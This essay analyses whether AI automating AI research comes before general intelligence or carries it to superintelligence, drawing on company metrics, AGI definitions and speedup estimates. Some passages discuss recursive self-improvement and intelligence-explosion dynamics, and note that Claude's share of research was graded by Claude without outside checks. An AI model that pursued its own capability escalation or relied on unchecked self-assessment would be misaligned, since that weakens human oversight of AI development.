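# Does AI that helps build AI come before general intelligence, or does it carry general intelligence to superintelligence?

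## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable or more efficient, such as writing code, running experiments, preparing data and training models. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. AI systems now do a growing share, and there are two common accounts of where that leads. In the first, AI's help with research is a main cause of artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as able as a person across most mental work. In the second, that help becomes decisive only once such a system exists, and then turns it into a superintelligence, a system far more able than any person. The accounts cover different periods, so they could both be true, though neither is certain to be.

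### General intelligence and superintelligence

Many AI systems outperform people at a single task. Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* gives the example of predicting protein structures, a superhuman ability that does not carry over to other disciplines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system that matches the median person across most cognitive tasks. Other authors use a higher standard, which changes some of the answers.

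Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its exact definition also varies. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes a system that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires a system more capable than large organizations of people. A system that outperforms every individual chemist might still be less capable than a chemical company, so the DeepMind definition puts ASI further from AGI and leaves more progress for AI's own research to make between the two.

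### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Automation of AI research means that AI systems take over that work from people, partly or fully. Recursive self-improvement is a repeated process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. Conitzer writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that current systems' abilities in programming, mathematics, research and sustained, coherent work now make it seem plausible.

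Companies disagree about what the phrase means. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that some count any feedback from AI on improving a model, while others count only AI that works towards that goal with full autonomy. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it strictly as a system that designs and develops its own successor unaided, and says the company has not reached that point. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a more modest kind has gone on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. It is therefore already routine under the loose definition but has never happened under the strict one. The definition above falls between the two, because it allows people to stay involved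 but requires each round to leave AI better at the work of the next.

That condition rules out many kinds of self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, discusses a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. If someone ran it on its own source code, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it would stop getting faster. The program would have improved itself, but it would be no better at finding improvements. On Yampolskiy's account, buying more memory doesn't meet the condition either; the system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

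Researchers seldom check the condition properly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, coded 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They distinguish a better final system from a better "improver", the procedure that proposes changes. To show that the improver got better, an experimenter has to give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget, and compare what each builds. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, and only 4 compared the two improvers from the same starting point with the same budget. A paper's description of its system as recursively self-improving is therefore weak evidence that any recursive improvement took place.

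The "self" in "self-improvement" can also mislead, since no single program has to rewrite itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as a property of a whole research system, including its people. The key factors in that model are how strongly better AI raises research productivity, how long the benefit takes to feed back, and how much harder further improvement gets as capability advances. People can still play a substantial part in the loop if the system evaluates and absorbs AI's contributions efficiently. Yampolskiy classed mixed human-machine teams as "indirect" recursive improvement, and doubted that the teams of his day counted as self-improvement at all, because their scientists stay unenhanced. The wider reading seems more useful for a question about the pace of AI progress, which includes progress that people helped to make.

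### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's account of its own history gives a rough sequence of stages. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code. Then chatbots produced short snippets, which people copied into their editors. Coding agents, AI programs that take actions on a computer, could then write and edit whole files. Current agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The remaining stage is a model that builds and trains its successor.

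How much the person leaves for the AI to decide matters more than the tools. Anthropic illustrates this with an engineer's career. A beginner gets a specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to design the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build. Anthropic reports that Claude can take a goal and find the method but still falls well short of people in choosing goals. Skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing is called research taste. Der Spiegel (2026) reported a test for the highest level of independence, under which a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that down into smaller tasks by itself.

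*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint of September 2026, puts the same range on a five-level scale. Duan and colleagues, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, wrote the paper. It has not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* At level 1, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve without human intervention*, an AI system only carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At level 2 it chooses how to upgrade itself. In the later stages it determines what new information or experience it needs, and it adapts to changes after deployment. At level 5 it continually refines the methods by which AI improves. Duan and colleagues gave no timetable, but they expected the path up the scale to be fairly clear in software engineering and harder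 in robotics and scientific discovery.

The scale ranks only autonomy. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes autonomy from the strength of the evidence for improvement. For example, in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write control programs for a robot, test them in simulation and repair them. They place this loop at the scale's first three levels. But the model's weights, prompts and tools stayed fixed, so the robot's skills could improve without the model getting any better at improving them.

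Conversely, an AI system at level 1, which only follows instructions, could in principle do nine-tenths of a laboratory's hours of work and greatly speed up that work. Full automation requires much more, because people would no longer supply the methods or choose what to work on.

### The two views, claim by claim

The first-step view is that AI systems short of AGI will do enough AI research to be a main cause of AGI's arrival. "Main cause" has to mean that without this work AGI would come much later, or not at all. The view rests on three claims:

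1. AI systems short of AGI can do AI research.
2. Their work speeds up AI progress materially.
3. That progress leads to AGI.

The claim about ability is the easiest to test, by looking for systems that produce research results people would otherwise have had to produce but that still fail at ordinary tasks most people can do.

The claim about speed is harder, because speeding up one part of AI development speeds up the whole by less. Such a gain is usually called uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds something up. Uplift means little unless one knows whether it applies to a task, a researcher or all of AI progress. Figures from Genewein and colleagues show how much this can matter. They estimate that each year better hardware multiplies the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5, investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation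 needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. This is the yearly growth factor of "effective compute", the stock of computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

Suppose that AI researchers doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and changed nothing else. Two years of algorithmic gains would fit into one, so the factor of 3 would become 9 and the product would rise from 11.25 to about 34. Effective compute would then reach any given level only about 1.45 times as fast (the ratio of the logarithms of 34 and 11.25). These estimates are rough, and the overall speedup would be larger if AI also sped up chip design.

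Even a large speed-up in AI research may not lead to AGI. Faster research could produce models that are cheaper and better at programming, but AGI could still require some idea that neither people nor AI have found.

The bridge view is that AI's research work becomes decisive only once systems are generally intelligent, and is then the main route from AGI to ASI. It also has three parts:

1. General ability comes before full automation of AI research.
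2. Full automation accelerates AI progress.
3. That acceleration is the main route to ASI.

The claim about order would be false if an AI system could run a research laboratory unaided but could not match the median person at other work. The claim about acceleration would be false if people handed the last of the research over to AI and progress went no faster than growth in computing hardware could explain. Even if progress does accelerate, there are other possible routes to ASI. Genewein and colleagues describe four paths from AGI to ASI: recursive improvement, scaling AGI up, a shift to a new kind of AI, and large collectives of AI agents that are superintelligent together. These may all happen in parallel, which would make it hard to tell afterwards which was the main one.

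Read literally, "decisive only once systems are generally intelligent" excludes the first-step view. The three component claims don't exclude it, because they concern full automation and what follows, and allow for partial help earlier. The table is based on the component claims.

| | All three bridge claims hold | At least one bridge claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| All three first-step claims hold | Partial help from AI brings AGI much sooner. Full automation comes after AGI and carries it to ASI. | AI's help brings AGI much sooner. ASI then comes mainly by another route, or never; or full automation arrives before general ability does. |
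| At least one first-step claim fails | People reach AGI mainly through their own research and more compute. AGI then takes over AI research, and that leads to ASI. | People may reach AGI mainly by their own work, with ASI coming chiefly through scale or new ideas; or progress stops before either. |

Public statements often fit several cells. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that his company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and, as Live Science reported, he called self-improving AI the first step towards ASI. His claim would hold whether the self-improvement loop starts before or after AGI.

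### Where the idea came from

Early authors already differed over the stage at which self-improvement would matter. Yampolskiy observes that many of them hoped it would be an easier path to true artificial intelligence, which is an early form of the view that AI that helps build AI comes before general intelligence. He traces this hope to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed to program something like a child's mind and educate it into an adult one. This process would take a machine from below human level to human level, but people would do the teaching, and the child machine would do no AI research.

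In 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, put self-improvement first. He expected programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement to set off a rapid evolutionary process, in which the phenomena people call intelligence would begin to appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI", from 2001 and 2007, mostly fits the same order. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes his idea as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not only its performance at tasks. The name suggests something that starts small and grows, though nothing in the definition stops the growth at human level.

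The British mathematician I. J. Good put the start much later. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Read literally, his machine is past AGI before the explosion begins, and already superintelligent by most current definitions, although people often cite him for the passage from AGI to ASI. The bridge view starts from ordinary human ability instead, which makes the argument less secure because a machine that matches the median person may be no better at AI research than that person is.

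Ray Solomonoff added the mathematics in 1985, and Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement. Under exponential growth, a quantity x grows in proportion to itself, dx/dt = kx, and doubles at regular intervals. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with x. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx², with the solution x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), where x₀ is the starting value. This becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). No real system reaches that point, because frictions bend the curve into an S well before then. The equation doesn't specify how capable AI must be when the feedback starts, so the same curve could describe a feedback loop that starts before or after AGI.

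Yampolskiy reports an objection that applies to both views. Some critics hold that recursive self-improvement takes more than human ability to "get the ball rolling", so the process that should produce superhuman AI needs superhuman AI to begin. If they are right, neither systems short of AGI nor AGI that only matches a person can start the process. People or more compute would first have to raise AI above human level.

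The objection looks too strong as a claim about AI research in general. Until recently, humans built every AI system, working in large groups by trial and error, with nobody understanding the whole. Many copies of an AI system could divide the work in the same way. The objection has more force against the older picture of one program that understands and redesigns itself. Yampolskiy left that case unsettled. He thought the subject's fundamental open problem was whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one.

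## Does the answer change with the definition of AGI?

The answer depends largely on the definition. The first-step and bridge views differ on whether AI's own research matters most before or after AGI, and the threshold for AGI determines how much of that research counts as coming before it. Two people who define AGI differently can therefore agree on every event and date but disagree about which view is right.

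### Five thresholds

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the median-person threshold. They expect the first system that meets it to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms. Its 2018 charter, as quoted by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system has to be autonomous as well as broadly capable. A system that did excellent work only when a person directed every step would not qualify.

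The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey of forecasters, uses a much more demanding definition. The system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

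Some forecasters define AGI more strictly, as a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues would put expert-level ability across a broad set of tasks somewhere between AGI and ASI, and call it "a form of" superintelligence. They would therefore consider a system that just met the stricter definition to be well past AGI.

AGI can also be defined by the ability to automate AI research. Scientific American comes close to this definition when it argues that, for superintelligence, the label matters less than whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself.

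| Threshold for AGI | Whom the system has to match or beat | On what | Must it be able to automate AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Genewein and colleagues) | The median person | Most cognitive tasks | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, at no stated level | Most economically valuable work | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Most of it |
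| Top-expert standard | The best human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes, with small gaps at most |
| Research-automation standard | Human AI researchers | All of AI research | Yes, by definition |

The last column matters most for the bridge view, which needs general ability to come before full automation of AI research. AI researcher is a mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would already outperform strong AI researchers at nine-tenths of their tasks. The remaining tenth could include research taste, in which case people would still choose the experiments. The top-expert standard leaves almost no such gap, so it follows from the definition that AI must become able to automate research either before AGI or at about the same time. Google DeepMind's threshold leaves the order open, because the median person cannot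 do AI research.

The human standard can also rise over time. Genewein and colleagues note that people become more capable as their technology improves, so they compare AGI with today's humans. The Forecasting Research Institute uses professionals' performance in 2025 as its standard. OpenAI's definition gives no date, so on one reading each new system has to outperform workers who already have help from the previous one.

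Not everyone uses a single threshold, either. METR describes a five-level scale that Google DeepMind published in 2023, from "Emerging" AGI, which matches unskilled humans, to "Superhuman" AGI, which outperforms all skilled humans. DeepMind rated ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, as "Emerging". If AGI begins at that level, nearly all of AI's help with AI research has come after AGI.

### One history, two answers

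A hypothetical timeline shows how much the answer depends on the threshold for AGI. Suppose AI systems reach four milestones between 2028 and 2035, and we also know when they would have reached each one if people had done all the AI research.

| Ability reached | Date | Date if people had done all the research | Counts as AGI under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of coding | 2028 | 2028 | None of the five thresholds |
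| Full automation of AI research | 2030 | 2031 | The research-automation standard |
| Median human on most cognitive tasks | 2032 | 2045 | Google DeepMind's threshold |
| Top expert on all cognitive tasks | 2035 | 2060 | The top-expert standard |

Suppose too that AI's research produces ASI in 2037, and that people alone would have needed until the next century.

If AGI is defined as AI that fully automates AI research, it arrives in 2030. AI's earlier help, including two years of fully automated coding, brings that date forward by only one year, which is hardly enough to make that help a main cause. From then on, AI does all the research, progress accelerates, and ASI follows seven years later. This is the bridge view, except that the definition makes general ability and full automation the same event.

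Under Google DeepMind's threshold, AGI arrives in 2032. By then, systems short of AGI have done all AI research for two years and brought AGI forward by 13 years. The first-step view is therefore correct under this definition. The bridge view is wrong about the order, because full automation comes before general ability, but it is still right that research by AI leads from AGI to ASI.

An even stricter definition of AGI strengthens the first-step view. Under the top-expert standard, AGI arrives in 2035, by which time AI's research has saved 25 years, and ASI follows only two years later. The milestones don't give exact dates for the other two thresholds, but both are probably reached between 2032 and 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold could be reached later if the system were too expensive to run. OpenAI's could be reached later if robots lagged behind, since its charter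 doesn't exclude physical work.

The order of events in this example is an assumption, but the two definitions also give different answers under the opposite order. If the median-human milestone moves to 2029, with or without AI's help, and the other dates stay the same, Google DeepMind's threshold puts AGI a year before full automation of AI research, as the bridge view expects. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold still puts AGI several years after full automation, with research done by AI as a main cause. Both definitions are in serious use, and a forecaster who switched between them would change sides without learning anything new about AI.

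### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

The same problem arose on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a news conference that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He added that he personally thought "we're there". Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no such formal claim.

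Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Brockman shared the post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". His wording allows at least three start dates for that era.

Neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed. According to Fortune (2026), Huang had described AGI in March as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not mention that standard in September. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term, as 吴 (2026) reported in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*.

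Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With this second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

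That is strong evidence of efficient learning within these games. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are closed and deterministic, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve the benchmark with the standard software. It praised Astra as a major advance but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

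Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry's claims, made a similar objection. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected many failures on open-ended, real-world tasks. He pointed to ten tasks from a 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The AGI Society reports that both men regarded success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. On launch day, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. According to Business Today, he credited Astra with one or two in his later reply to Huang.

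The analyst firm Forrester takes the opposite side in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It argues that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had helped develop a different definition before he turned to this list. Under that definition, from *A Definition of AGI*, an AI must match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Forrester has a point about changing standards, although Brockman and Huang never committed to a specific standard.

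The case for calling Astra AGI is weaker under the more concrete definitions than its headline score suggests. According to Business Standard, Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores make it hard to defend the claim that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, though they can't settle the question without human scores on the same tests. It would be harder still to show that Astra beats the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job.

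How to count Astra's own research depends on whether Astra is called AGI, even though its contribution would be the same either way. If Astra is AGI, then AGI arrived while people still directed AI research, and any full automation will come later, as the bridge view predicts. If Astra is not AGI, then whatever it contributes to the first real AGI is evidence for the first-step view.

### Definitions of recursive self-improvement

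Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" can also assume part of the answer. Some writers define it as an approach to AGI in which a system repeatedly modifies itself, becoming more intelligent with each round of changes. This places the process before AGI, as the first-step view does. Others have described it as something that an early AGI does to itself on the way to superintelligence, which matches the bridge view.

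Scientific American makes the second assumption in an argument about present systems. It suggests that general, flexible reasoning may be the missing piece, and asks how short the step to superhuman performance would be once AI could apply such reasoning to its own code, data and training. But its example of rapid self-improvement didn't require general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times, and surpassed earlier versions that had already beaten the best human players. As the program improved, it learned from games against a stronger opponent, so the process was arguably recursive, but it only made the program better at Go.

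A neutral definition leaves open how capable the first system must be, but how independently it works still matters. Anthropic's strict definition allows no human help, so it excludes all research that people and AI do together. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the same distinction in October 2025, in remarks that Scientific American quotes, when he said the field had AI that improves "bits of the next AI" but not yet self-improving AI. Under this definition, the first-step view could be entirely right without any recursive self-improvement before AGI, because partial help from AI might bring AGI forward by a decade and still not count as recursive self-improvement.

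ARC Prize is considering how its future benchmarks could evaluate recursive self-improvement. It will first have to choose which of these meanings to test. A test of whether AI can redesign itself unaided would miss most of the help with AI development that the first-step view relies on.

### Order and cause

The remaining disagreement is about facts. Without the word "AGI", the question is whether AI becomes able to automate AI research before or after it matches the median person at most other mental work. In the invented history, it does so two years before, whichever definition of AGI is used. Two people who both accept Google DeepMind's threshold could still disagree about the order in the real world if one thinks research requires broad ability and the other thinks a specialized AI could do it.

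Single abilities are also easier to date than general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues expect AI's abilities to stay uneven, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, which makes it hard to tell when a system passes "most" tasks. 吴 reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, expects no visible turning point, even in hindsight.

Order alone doesn't establish cause. Suppose that people working without AI would also have reached median-human ability in 2032, instead of 2045. The observable events in the invented history would stay the same, with AI taking over research in 2030 and broad ability following two years later. But AI's research would not have made that ability arrive any sooner, so the first-step view would be false under Google DeepMind's threshold. Only the column of dates without AI would change, and researchers can only estimate those dates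 by measuring how much AI speeds up the work.

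## How much of AI development does AI do now, and has it sped up progress?

Public evidence about AI's share of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. AI companies mostly count output, such as lines of code, tasks completed or hours of agent time. The first-step view requires AI progress itself to become materially faster, and output can rise greatly while progress speeds up only a little.

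### What the companies count

Anthropic publishes the most detailed numbers. It says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before it released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably too low, because Anthropic can't trace the origin of every line, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include some that other software generated automatically.

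So the figure is probably accurate as a share of lines, but it doesn't measure how much of the research Claude does. If an engineer spends a week working out why a training run fails and Claude then writes a 200-line fix, all 200 lines count as Claude's.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the rate had stayed flat. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of its staff, but not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

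Google says that AI plays a part in "almost all work that involves writing code or configuration", as well as in technical design and research ideas, though how much varies with the task. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes this statement from a METR report. The statement contains no percentage to compare with Anthropic's.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers all of its AI research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that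 Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and worked at AL3 or above on more than 90%. None of the work reached AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise took place in about five months.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people do these tasks and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

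So Claude graded Claude's contribution, with no outside check. The 26% is a rough figure for two other reasons. A task counts as soon as it moves from AL3 to AL4, so the index can jump while the work changes gradually. The sample may also include jobs that nobody would do without Claude, because researchers had already organized their work around it by July.

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, again as judged by a Claude model. In one case, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take a person two to three days.

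Anthropic also gives every new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Its engineers have presumably already removed the easy inefficiencies there. Comparing the models with each other or with the skilled researcher is more informative. Claude went from slightly worse than the researcher to far better in eleven months. But the test fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, and much of research consists of choosing those.

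OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the company's main milestone, a "research intern", as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached this milestone. In mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, now used more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

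An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent produces. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so the agents can't account for the whole increase.

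OpenAI's data suggests that agents save people time. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding sessions where it helped colleagues fix their experiments. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but says that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these metrics because research has many other bottlenecks.

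### Output, time saved and progress

Output, time saved, and progress are easy to confuse. Output is what people and AI produce together, such as code merged or experiments run. Time saved is how much faster a researcher gets through work that matters. Progress is how fast AI systems improve.

AI can speed up coding a lot while speeding up research much less. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 30% of research time and that AI does 80% of the coding ten times faster. The rest of the work takes as long as before. Coding now takes 30% × (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 8.4% of the original total. Adding the other 70% gives 78.4%, so research runs about 1.28 times faster (1/0.784). Even if AI did all of the coding instantly, research would run only 1.43 times faster (1/0.7), because the other 70% of the work would remain.

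The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code.

By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's research would go 1.35 times faster if the 26% is a share of working time, the tasks Claude leads take people no time, and nothing else has changed. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work, or smaller, since supervision takes time.

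Anthropic's researchers give much higher estimates. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

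Another difficulty is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic says work of this kind wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it gained only the value of the fixes, which is presumably less than the value of four years of an engineer's labour.

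So it matters what "four times as productive" means. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes a precise measure called serial labour acceleration. This is the number X for which the company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have everyone work X times faster at everything, including thinking and meetings. Redwood's low-confidence best guess is that X was about 1.55 at Anthropic, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It thinks that well-informed employees would also put X closer to 1.5 than to 4.

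It takes two more steps to get from there to the speed of AI progress. First, researchers need computing power for their experiments, and they don't get more of it by working faster. Redwood assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is labour acceleration and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. Second, part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, not better algorithms. Redwood puts that part at about a third. With C held at 1, the speed of AI progress relative to a world without AI assistance is:

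(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

A labour acceleration of 4 then makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The table applies the formula with all three.

| Labour acceleration | Speed of progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 (the illustrative coding example) | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
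| 1.55 (Redwood's guess for Anthropic) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey at face value) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |

In the illustrative example, AI that does most of the coding ten times faster makes AI progress about 10% faster. On Redwood's guess for Anthropic, the gain is about 18%. The formula may be wrong in its details, but any reasonable version greatly reduces the headline numbers.

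### Has the pace of progress changed?

If AI had already doubled the speed of progress, the speedup should be visible in measures of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, from September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

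Coding agents probably didn't cause the acceleration, because it began in spring 2024 and the amount of code per engineer at Anthropic didn't start to climb until 2025. Since then, Claude's share of the company's code has gone from a few per cent to more than 80%, while the index has kept rising at roughly the same rate. A doubling in the pace of progress would be easy to see in data like these, but a speedup of 10% or 20% would be hard to see.

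However, a steady trend doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. Progress might have slowed without AI's help, for example because the easier ideas had run out. Companies also take many months to develop a model, so the models that people can test today benefited little from the research that Claude led in August.

METR's time horizon gives a stronger impression of acceleration. It measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. Anthropic says it now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. But more computing power and new training methods could explain the faster doubling just as well as AI's own research could.

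Mythos Preview seemed to jump well ahead of the trend, but *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of its ECI score, gives several reasons for caution. Mythos may belong to a new tier of larger models, in which case the jump came from computing power and later models could return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own score relative to Epoch's independent evaluations. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted the score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. His conversion also needs checking, because he reportedly had Claude Opus do it and at least one other score in his graph doesn't match the public number.

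Anthropic has not claimed that AI has doubled its pace of progress. When it assessed the risks of Mythos Preview, it used a doubling as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" and estimated that this would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood agrees that AI hasn't doubled the pace, but thinks Anthropic's estimate makes a doubling look too distant. On Redwood's formula, a labour acceleration of about 5.3 would be enough, and it understands that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8. If Anthropic's employees really were four times as productive, the company would be close to its own threshold.

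Anthropic and Redwood also disagree about what a speed-up would imply. Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused a recent speed-up, earlier models must have been responsible, so it would not count against Mythos Preview. Redwood considers this backward, because if weaker models could speed up research substantially, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The essay called for government regulation and a broader slowdown, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Recursive self-improvement has not started by Anthropic's strict definition, but the companies' figures support Amodei's claim if partial help from AI counts. Those figures don't show that overall progress has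 become much faster.

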